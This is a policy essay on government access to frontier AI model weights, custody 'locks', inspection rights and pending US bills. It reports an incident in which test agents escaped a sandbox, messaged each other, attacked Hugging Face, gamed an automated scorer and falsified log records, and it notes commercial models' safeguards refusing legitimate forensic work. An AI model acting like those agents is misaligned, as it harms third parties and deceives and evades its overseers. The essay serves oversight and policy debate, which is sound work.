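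A wartime exception would have to define war narrowly. The D.C. Circuit cited a war in April 2026 when it refused to suspend the label on Anthropic, so a rule entitling the government to the weights "in wartime" might have applied immediately.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A milder version of the first scenario happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and was running them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They took over a server that supplied software to the sandbox, used it to leave each other messages, and got onto the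 internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What happened | Response |
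|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Staff trace this to the test but advise that they need not stop it |
| July 5 | Staff find that somebody has taken over the software server | They rebuild it, and cyber tests resume on July 7 |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | It tells the police but does not know whose model is responsible |
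| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | Staff find one more version on July 29 and shut that down too |

Hugging Face discovered the attack, and OpenAI took another week to discover that its own agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. The connection became clear three days later, when OpenAI's staff found stolen credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognized two of them. By then, 23 days had passed since the first alert in the table. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last hostile action came on July 13, after Hugging Face had cut network access, so OpenAI's containment did not end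 that attack. It did stop a different attack, in which agents had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on July 19.

Having the weights would almost certainly not have helped the government. The research model was an internal prototype that only a few employees used, so an agency with a copy of every released OpenAI model would not have had it. Even with a copy, the agency could not have used it to learn what the copies in OpenAI's data center were doing. OpenAI could have switched off its agents on June 27, but its staff did not think they needed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists that day's events among several warnings that the company missed or ignored.

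An incident report might have helped more, but only if OpenAI had recognized an incident worth reporting, which it probably would not have in June. The takeover of the software server on July 5 was more obviously serious. A regulator who heard about it that day would have had about three days before agents got back onto the internet. The regulator might have filed the report and done nothing. But when Hugging Face came forward, a regulator with that report on file could have suspected a link before OpenAI did, and a shutdown order on July 16 might have prevented the events of July 19.

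The attack also moved faster than any official could respond. OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff should pause an experiment if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. A government can require such a procedure and punish a company that ignores it, but someone at the developer has to pause the experiment.

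Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports one argument for a government holding model weights, though not necessarily a frontier developer's. The company's investigators first asked commercial models to analyze the attackers' commands, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network. A government should have a capable model ready that it can run privately and without refusals. An open model was good enough in this July incident, but it might not be if an attacker's model were several years ahead.

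People who want stronger powers can point out that this attack was unusually easy to notice. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that led other agents astray. But METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most of the conditions behind the attack are therefore probably common, even if such attacks are rare.

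In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) observes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He also asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law. A country under attack from a foreign model can't order the developer to stop it, so it has to rely on the developer's own government. That is a good reason for every government with a frontier developer to have a working shutdown power. Giving Washington a copy of the model as well would not reassure anyone abroad.

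### What inspectors need

Outside an emergency, a government mostly needs to know whether a developer's safety claims are true. The investigation of the July attack is unusually detailed evidence of how much outsiders can learn without the weights. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, as well as hosted access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

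This was enough to produce an account that differs from the company's own on an important point. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also found that about 7 percent of the records contained false entries, because agents had discovered how to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the examples they found were small tests. A copy of the weights would not have corrected any of these entries, because the problem was in the records.

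OpenAI controlled the terms of the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, none of which covered whether its safeguards and response had been adequate. It could remove anything it had not already made public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI was generous with data, but they admit that some of their editorial decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader called for a law forcing companies to accept independent investigators after a severe incident. Such a law would solve most of these problems, and it could do so without giving the government the weights.

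How much access an inspector needs depends on the claim being checked. Ordinary hosted access is enough to test a product's safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Fable 5, because the tester only has to try to get around them. OpenAI claims that its agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. An outsider could check this by running the same model with and without them, if OpenAI offered both versions.

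To test a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, an inspector needs its safeguards turned off. Otherwise, the inspector can't tell whether a model that refuses to design an attack is able to design one. OpenAI switched off its filters in July for this reason. Wijk and colleagues needed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters just to read about the attack, and OpenAI provided it as a hosted service. Officials who want to ask about nuclear weapons may be unable to send their questions to a company's servers. They would then need a copy of the model on a classified network, but only temporarily, and they would not need to retrain it.

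A tester needs to train the model further when the danger is that somebody will steal or publish it. Anyone who obtains the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the tester has to do the same to see how dangerous the result is. The developer can run this training on its own machines, following the tester's instructions, provided the tester can verify what the developer did.

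Claims about a model's motives are the hardest to check. In the first scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the model behaves well in nearly every test, and nobody can tell whether its good behavior is sincere. An inspector would want to examine the model's internals and see how its behavior changed during training. OpenAI did some of this after the attack, reviewing the research model's reasoning at different stages of one training run. It found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often because doing so was sometimes rewarded. Wijk and colleagues couldn't repeat this work because the origins of the behavior were outside their remit. They also couldn't question the research model, since OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

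A regulator with the power to make OpenAI reopen the model under supervision could have gone further. A regulator that held the weights could have too, but it would have lacked the earlier versions, the training tasks and the records of what OpenAI rewarded. These are all at the developer's offices, and they may be as valuable as the final weights for investigating why a model behaves as it does. The regulator would also need a way to stop the company from destroying them. OpenAI preserved its research model, but a company that expected a prosecution might not, so the regulator should order the company early on to keep the evidence. If officials did not trust the company to obey, they could put a sealed copy of the weights in custody.

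### A second copy to steal

Any copy outside the developer's control, even a sealed one, is another target for thieves. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and a 2 percent chance of stealing them from a government laboratory. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9 percent. These numbers are invented, but any chance of theft from the laboratory would raise the combined risk, even if the government guards its copy better than the developer does.

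Moving the only copy to a safer place would reduce the risk, and Wasil and colleagues suggest something closer to this. In their 2024 theft scenario, company security could not keep out a determined state. They suggest that the government might require especially dangerous research to be done in an isolated national laboratory, with security clearances and strict limits on who can reach the weights. But a developer cannot serve customers or train a successor from a laboratory it cannot enter, so this amounts to taking over its business. As long as the company keeps operating, it will need its own copy, and the government's will be an extra one.

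Governments also lose secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the National Security Agency, and within weeks criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The agency had far more experience guarding secrets than a new AI regulator would. *Certified Safe* recommends strong information and personnel security at the regulator, even though its proposal would not require the regulator to hold the weights. A regulator that held weights from several competing developers would be a better target than any one developer.

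OpenAI's cleanup after the July attack shows why the number of copies matters. The company moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, deleted the copies researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys. Yet a little-used version went unnoticed until July 29, even though OpenAI was searching its own systems. If a government agency had also held copies, someone would have had to find and secure those too, and OpenAI could not have done it.

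A copy of the weights kept for emergencies can be safer than one in daily use. An agency could keep it encrypted and offline, store the key elsewhere, and decrypt it only in an emergency. But officials would have to test it from time to time to know that it worked, replace it whenever the developer released a better model, and keep trained staff and suitable chips ready to run it. Each test and replacement would give thieves another chance to steal it. That risk may be worth taking to prepare for a developer's collapse or a war that cuts off its data centers, since a government without a copy might then have no model at all. In the other emergencies, the developer would still be operating, and officials could usually get what they need by ordering it to help.

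## Who has the right to decide?

Even if officials could get what they need in an emergency by giving a developer an order, they would still need the authority to give it. People can agree about what would happen if a government got the weights and still disagree about who is entitled to decide. Residents who think their city council chose the wrong site for a school usually accept that the choice belonged to the council. Likewise, a government might be entitled to the weights, and a company might have no right to withhold them, even if the government would use them badly.

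### Elected officials and weapons

In February, Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Semafor reports that the military sees a model as being like any other weapon it buys, and so believes it should make the final decision about how to use it. Emil Michael defended this view in remarks that Lawfare quotes, saying that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that it is "undemocratic" for one company to impose policies beyond what Congress has passed.

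Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argues that even a reasonable-sounding restriction gives a supplier power. Suppose a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defense. If the navy stations a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers this aggression, someone must decide whether the ships' autonomous guns are defensive. If the supplier decides, executives whom voters cannot remove are making foreign policy.

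In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes Luckey with approval but bases his own argument on power. In January, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

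This may be a good prediction of what a powerful state will do, but it doesn't show that the state has a right to do it. The Chinese government could reason the same way about a Chinese developer. Thompson comes closer to an argument about authority when he asks what should decide which uses are acceptable, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He admits that AI makes him uneasy about surveillance, because much of people's protection used to come from how hard it was to watch them. But he wants new laws to deal with this, and thinks relying on an unelected executive instead leads toward despotism.

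Luckey and Thompson are right that the public did not choose Amodei and cannot vote him out, but the public did not elect Hegseth either. Hegseth's authority comes from the president and statutes, so the democratic argument supports him only as far as those statutes go. Elected officials also disagreed with each other. On the day of Hegseth's deadline, Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter to Hegseth saying that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands", and Breaking Defense reported that senior senators on the Armed Services Committee had urged the Pentagon to settle.

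The podcast host Robert Wiblin answers the charge that Anthropic's supporters are anti-democratic by pointing out that people can judge a decision's outcome as well as the process behind it. Someone can believe that officials should normally decide and still be glad that a company resisted a particular decision. That is a fair account of how individuals form moral judgments, but a country still needs a rule about whose judgment prevails when Amodei and Hegseth weigh process and outcome differently.

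### What a supplier may decline

Dean Ball, who was the lead drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that thousands of companies already limit how the military uses their technology. A satellite company may forbid use in certain countries. A manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, so that flying it in others breaches the warranty. A contractor may keep the intellectual property in a weapon it developed with public money.

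Ball distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. Telling the air force that a jet is not certified above some altitude is different from telling pilots that they may not fly there. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles the manufacturer's certificate, because it rested largely on a claim that current models are too unreliable. Its limit on domestic surveillance was mainly about policy. Ball concedes that companies probably should not ask for policy limits and that the military probably should not accept them. But two administrations had accepted Anthropic's, and no law forbade them. He thinks the department should have canceled the contract and written a procurement rule against such terms.

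On this narrow point, the two camps almost agree. Thompson suggests the dispute was arguably ending as it should when the department replaced Anthropic with another supplier. Amodei accepted, in a statement DW quotes, that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. The camps still disagree about whether officials may punish a supplier for declining, or take what it will not sell.

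Ball bases his answer on private property. He imagines the military asking to buy every individual's search records from Google, for any use, and threatening to label the company a supply chain risk if it objects. The military would pay, but Google could not set terms or refuse to sell. Ball sees no difference in principle between this and Anthropic's dispute in February. His example fits a demand for the weights even better, since officials would get the developer's main asset and could use it for anything.

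However, property rights are not enough to support a developer's refusal. When a government takes land for a road, the owner may challenge the taking in court or dispute the price, but may not booby-trap the land to prevent it. Claims of conscience have a similar limit. Many countries with a military draft have excused people whose beliefs forbid them to fight. An objector with such an exemption may refuse to carry a rifle, but may not lock the armory to keep rifles from everyone else. A developer might reply that it built the armory. That is a strong answer to an order to build something new, because the engineers would have to do work they think wrong, but a weaker answer to an order to hand over a copy of existing weights.

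### Leaving it to Congress

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts that Anthropic may keep its red lines and that the Pentagon may find another vendor. "Neither side gets to conscript the other," he writes. He objects to a defense secretary and a chief executive settling the rules for military AI between themselves. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions.

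The F-35 is a less helpful comparison for a government that wants the weights. The Pentagon can fly the plane wherever it likes, but it did not get everything Lockheed knows about building one, and it has struggled for years to obtain technical data it needs for repairs. The freedom to use a product does not normally include a right to what is needed to make or change it.

Rozenshtein doesn't trust the Trump administration to stay within the law, and he calls siding with Anthropic against it "the easy case". To test the principle, he imagines a more normal administration in 2029 whose supplier is Elon Musk's xAI. If xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, many of Anthropic's current supporters would want the president to be able to drop it. The test is harder if xAI also has the only model that can do the work, because people who favor a developer's veto would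 then have to accept one from a developer whose politics they dislike.

He also prefers legislation on practical grounds, because a company's refusal binds only that company, while a statute would still apply after the government changed suppliers. Congress could specify which systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public is entitled to know about their use. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) goes further and proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch deploys advanced AI in the functions it could most easily abuse. A similar rule for model weights could specify which agency can ask for them, what it must prove, and which judge hears the objection.

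Congress has mostly not decided. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a policy vacuum in which the main constraint on military AI is Pentagon guidance calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Ball thinks passing a law is "increasingly a joke" as a way to get something done in America, which is why people turn to contracts. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines several legislative proposals that followed the Anthropic dispute, but these are not binding unless enacted.

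Michael treats the laws Congress has passed as the only limit on the department, but a developer can draw the opposite conclusion from Congress's silence. Under the rule of law, private people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and officials may compel them only when the law gives them the power. If Congress has said nothing about handing over weights, a developer is therefore free to refuse, and an official who wants to force it must find a statute. This gives developers the better claim for now, but anyone who relies on it has to accept the result if Congress later requires developers to give up a copy.

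### Keeping the state out

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejects government control of AI more generally. He wrote it four days before the Commerce Department's June letter, when both parties were discussing public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each large AI company, and Trump officials had reportedly talked to developers about taking shares. Thierer opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalization.

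He regards a market as a way of discovering which ideas work. Many companies try different things, customers choose, and most ideas fail. A government that owns part of the industry must instead decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He fears for free speech as well as innovation, because AI handles information. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

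Much of Thierer's argument doesn't apply to an order for a single copy of the weights, because the order would not make the government an owner. His preference for general rules is more relevant. On his view, a law that set the same conditions of access for every frontier developer would be less objectionable than an official singling out one company, as Hegseth did. But someone who accepts general rules has no obvious reason to let a developer refuse to comply with one. Thierer's reliance on competition is also less convincing at the frontier, where only a few companies can afford to train the best models. Thompson worries that a world of closed models would give their owners "unimaginable power". His solution is open-source AI, which would give the weights to everyone, including the government.

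These writers mostly argued about contracts and ownership. The table extends their reasoning to model weights. In it, "lock" means any arrangement that leaves a developer unable to hand over the weights.

| Who should decide | May a developer decline a contract? | May it defy a valid order for the weights? | May it build a lock in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials (Luckey, Thompson) | Yes, if it accepts losing the business | No | No |
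| The supplier (Ball) | Yes | No, but it may sue and demand payment | Perhaps, as a decision about its own product |
| Congress (Rozenshtein) | Yes | No, if Congress authorized the order | Not on its own authority |
| The market, under general rules (Thierer) | Yes | No, if the order applies a general rule | Perhaps, unless a general rule forbids it |

Even the writers most sympathetic to companies offer little support for defying a valid order. The main disagreement is about locks, which let a developer avoid the order without disobeying it.

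### Locks and lawful orders

Lawyers had this argument about encryption long before model weights became a concern. Rozenshtein (2019), in *Wicked Crypto*, explains that a company that keeps a copy of its customers' encryption keys can help customers who forget their passwords, and can also comply with a court order for their data. By the late 2010s, technology companies were helping with thousands of investigations every few months, and *Developments in the Law* (2018) concludes that they hold "extraordinary power" in choosing how to respond to government requests.

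Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) describes three ways technology companies resist government surveillance. They can insist on proper procedure and fight orders in court, rally voters and legislators to change the law, or redesign their products to make surveillance harder, which Rozenshtein calls "technological unilateralism". He thinks the lawsuits and campaigns can strengthen democratic control because they expose secret programs to judges, Congress and the public. Redesigning a product undermines that control when it stops the government from using powers it lawfully has.

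By that standard, Anthropic behaved well in 2026. It sued, published its reasons and left Congress free to overrule it. Locking its weights would have been different, because a lock blocks every order alike. Suppose a federal judge hears both sides and orders a developer to give outside examiners a copy of its newest model, because there is good evidence that its executives planted a hidden loyalty in it. A week later, a president who has been ignoring court rulings sends officers for the same file. Any employee could tell these demands apart, but a lock that the developer set a year earlier would stop both, protecting the guilty executives as well as the public.

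The encryption debate also shows how hard it is to measure the harm from denying the government access. *Wicked Crypto* cites an FBI estimate that the bureau held more than a thousand phones it could not open, and a National Academies report that found a "serious and growing" effect on investigators' ability to collect readable data. But nobody can know how those investigations would have gone without encryption. In Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data*, Rozenshtein advises officials not to seek court orders for backdoors or laws against particular kinds of encryption, because this needlessly antagonizes the people whose help they need.

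One argument for encryption largely doesn't apply to a lock on model weights. Encryption protects millions of customers from thieves, and *Wicked Crypto* describes how people escaping violent partners depend on it to keep their messages and location secret. The same design that protects them also obstructs police, so society can't easily have the protection without the obstruction. A lock on weights would also make theft harder, but a developer could get much of that benefit from ordinary security and still be able to obey a court.

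The comparison with a warrant favors the developer in another way. A US warrant has to name the place officers will search and the things they will seize, and the search then ends. A judge who orders a developer to hand over its weights is giving officials a general-purpose tool they could use for years. She can decide whether the first use is lawful, but she cannot foresee all the later uses, and the agency need not return for approval. So the objection that a lock cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful orders is strongest when the order has a narrow purpose, such as examining a model for hidden loyalties. It is weaker when officials want to keep a copy, since the court could not control how they used it either.

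### When people cannot hold out

The best reply to the objection is that ordinary refusal depends on people, and it may fail when the public needs it most. An executive who can tell a judge from a usurper can still be frightened into obeying the usurper. A government willing to break the law can threaten to prosecute him, ruin his company or go after his family. The simplest method is to remove him, and Thompson's essay lists removing Amodei as one of the government's options. A replacement would have the same access to the weights and no history of refusing.

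A lock works differently because it takes effect before the threats begin. Once everybody knows that the chief executive cannot release the weights, there is less reason to threaten him. A constitutional two-term limit on presidents works the same way. It removes good presidents as well as bad ones, and its framers accept this because they don't trust anyone to decide at the time who should get an exception.

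But the public, or at least its representatives, adopts a constitution and can amend it. A company's directors would choose a lock on their own, and it would apply to future governments, including ones with excellent reasons to ask for the weights. If Congress authorized the lock, most of this objection would disappear, because the developer would be carrying out a public decision to deny the president access to the weights, much as Congress already decides which powers a president has.

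The case for a lock depends heavily on the quality of a country's institutions. To use invented numbers, suppose a government issues 100 orders for weights over many years, of which 5 are unlawful, and courts and stubborn executives would have stopped 4 of those 5 anyway. A lock then prevents 1 unlawful transfer but also blocks 95 lawful ones. If half the orders were unlawful and nobody could have stopped any of them, the lock would prevent 50 unlawful transfers and block 50 lawful ones. Someone who thinks the single unlawful transfer could end democracy may still prefer the lock in the first country, but that preference depends on an uncertain, extreme outcome, and some of the 95 lawful orders protect people.

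### Countries with and without independent courts

China is much closer to the second country. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. The article contains the words "in accordance with law", but a developer that thought an order unlawful would have no independent body to appeal to. That same year, China's top judge publicly urged courts to resist the idea of judicial independence. Chinese voters cannot replace the leadership, and the legislature does not act against it. So neither Luckey's argument nor Rozenshtein's advice to leave the decision to lawmakers applies there.

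Some Chinese orders could still be legitimate. People in Shanghai need somebody to stop a dangerous model as much as people in Chicago do, and the danger alone could justify an order to shut one down. An order to hand over the weights is harder to justify in that way, because it gives the state a tool that citizens cannot control. A Chinese developer that could put its weights beyond the reach of the security services would have a stronger moral case for doing so than any American developer.

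A Chinese developer's refusal would also be much less likely to succeed. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize its AI companies because it can already steer them through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power. Officials could decline to register a model with a lock, or cut off the company's chips. Beijing may hold back because heavy-handed control could drive away the engineers it depends on, but that restraint protects the industry's productivity more than anyone's rights. For many Chinese models, refusal would make little difference because the developers publish the weights and anyone, including the government, can download them.

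Among democracies, the form of the demand matters as well as the existence of courts. A government's case for asking a company to trust the process weakens as it hides more of its criteria. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, calls government access "neither novel nor necessarily illegitimate". It compares the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out when regulators may evaluate a general-purpose model, with an executive order that the White House published in early June. The American order invites developers to let the government preview certain models before release, and officials use a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, but a developer that wants to challenge an official's request has a stronger basis for doing so under the EU act, because it can read the rule and argue that the official has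 exceeded it.

Elections also give a government authority mainly over the people who take part in them. When the June letter cut off users in allied countries, those users had no vote in American elections and no part in the government's negotiations with Anthropic. An American president can claim a mandate from American voters to use a model in their defense, but not from the French or Japanese customers whose messages the model might one day be used to read. Those customers didn't elect Anthropic either, so this weakens the president's claim over them without strengthening the company's.

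The hardest case is a country that is moving from one kind of government to the other. Ball believes the American republic has been dying for most of his life and says he doesn't know how far the process has gone. Rozenshtein shares some of his distrust of the current administration but still wants rules that would suit a better one. If a developer waits for clear proof that the courts have failed, it will probably be too late to build a lock, because the government could by then forbid it or replace the people building it. But building one now would put the weights beyond the reach of judges who still rule against the government, as Judge Lin did.

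## Would regulators permit a design that cannot be complied with?

A developer that locked its weights away could truthfully tell the government that it cannot hand them over, but regulators could still stop it from selling the model. The lock might defeat an order that arrives after it is built, but not a rule against releasing any model whose weights the government cannot get. The United States has no such rule. One bill in Congress comes close to creating one, and several others would impose duties that the developer of a locked model could probably meet.

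### Four duties

A law can make a developer report on its models, admit evaluators, keep the ability to shut a model down, or hand over the weights. These duties require different kinds of control. To report an accident, the developer only has to know about it. Evaluators need a working model and, for some tests, a version with its safeguards off. To shut a model down, the developer needs control of the machines, but it can cut the power to a data center without being able to decrypt anything inside. Only handing over the weights requires a complete, readable copy of them.

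| Design | Report | Admit evaluators | Shut down | Hand over the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model and relies on trained refusals | Yes | Yes, though some tests need a version without the refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Developer hosts the model, and outside custodians must help unlock the stored copy | Yes | Yes for ordinary tests; custodians may have to approve deeper ones | Yes | Only with the custodians' help |
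| Developer keeps the weights in a country that forbids their release | Yes | Remotely, or on site if that country allows it | Yes, if it controls the machines from the US | Perhaps, at the risk of penalties abroad |
| Many participants each hold part of the model | Only what it can see | Queries, but probably not the whole model's internals | Only if the network depends on something it controls | No |

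Regulators have the most reason to object to the last design, because a developer that kept none of the model on its own machines could not shut it down either.

Outside custodians cause a smaller problem. If an evaluator needs to train the model further and a custodian can veto this, the evaluation may fail. The custodians could avoid that by agreeing in advance to give evaluators access.

Cutting off one user can also be harder than cutting off everyone, as Anthropic found in June when it could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. A developer that promises never to see who its customers are or what they ask would have the same trouble cutting off a dangerous user.

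### A voluntary preview

Current federal policy lets developers use any of these designs. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for previewing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners.

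The order calls for protections for confidentiality and intellectual property but does not define "access", so a developer could presumably offer hosted access. It also disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that the order relies on no particular statute, and that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without one.

In practice, a developer may feel less free to decline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not make it public. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covers and who has access to it. A developer that has not seen the framework's terms cannot check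 whether its custody arrangements would satisfy officials.

### Bills about stopping a model

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make the shutdown duty compulsory. It would apply to a company that hosts a model for others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

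After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to use any of these abilities. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime unless a court stepped in. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day.

The bill does not require the company to surrender the weights. After an order, the company must "preserve the model weights and telemetry", telemetry being the records of how the model ran. Outside custodians could help preserve the weights. If the developer is one of three custodians and any two can unlock the file, the other two can still recover the weights after the developer destroys its part of the key, as long as a copy of the file survives. The department could subpoena documents, and an official might argue that a file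 of weights is a document. But a judge would probably wonder why Congress told developers to preserve the weights if the department could collect them.

The strictest provision for a privacy-minded developer would require a company to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that it or the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, a crime or a breach of the terms of service. A service designed so that its operator could not tell users apart would violate this rule, even if the operator could shut down the entire service.

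The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would put more limits on officials. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict such a model if it posed an imminent risk of certain kinds of incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Both could cover models that the developer uses only internally, as well as later models trained on the banned model's outputs.

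The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and that a violation could cost up to $10 million a day. It describes these orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. The Commerce Department could then no longer use export controls for that purpose, although officials could still claim to be using them for another.

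An order under the FRONTIER Act could also depend on whether a developer has "specified safeguards or security measures". In principle, officials who thought a lock was dangerous could suspend the model until the developer changed its custody arrangements. But they would have to show that the lock contributed to an imminent catastrophe, which would be hard if the developer could still turn the model off.

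The two bills set very different reporting deadlines. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that somebody had taken over its software server. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit, the company could have waited until July 20 to report it, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit, the report would have been due on July 8, the day before the attack began. But that deadline starts only when a developer has good reason to believe it has lost control of a model, and OpenAI's staff might not have concluded that. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents inside structured tests and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

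### Bills about testing a model

The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to private reviewers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have access to whatever materials, staff and systems it reasonably needed. But the developer could require the auditor to work on the premises and forbid it to copy or remove anything, so the auditor could inspect the weights without taking them away.

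The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need continuous assessment by a government-licensed organization. They could impose only narrow restrictions on this organization, and it would have to disclose any serious limit on its access. If a custodian kept it away from the model's internals, it would therefore have to disclose this in writing, and the developer might be fined up to $1 million a day.

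A lock would help a developer meet another part of the FRONTIER Act, which requires a published plan for protecting weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". But a transfer under a valid court order is authorized, so the requirement is aimed at theft. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A developer could still build a lock because it feared its own government, but the bill doesn't support that reason.

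The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before first releasing them and again before deploying a substantially modified version, MeriTalk reports. Developers would also have to describe how they trained and tested the models and how they planned to deploy them. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to test for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

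The meaning of "access" could be seriously disputed under this bill. Hosted access would be enough for many tests, but the NSA might ask for its own copy of the model for classified ones. The NSA also uses frontier models in its intelligence work, so it would have a reason to keep a model it had borrowed for testing. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the NSA and the Department of War. If those rules let the NSA recommend changes to a developer's custody arrangements, the developer might have to choose between keeping those arrangements and releasing its product.

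### The bill that names the weights

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to provide whatever was necessary for the program "on request", which may include the code, the training data, and "model weights or other adjustable parameters".

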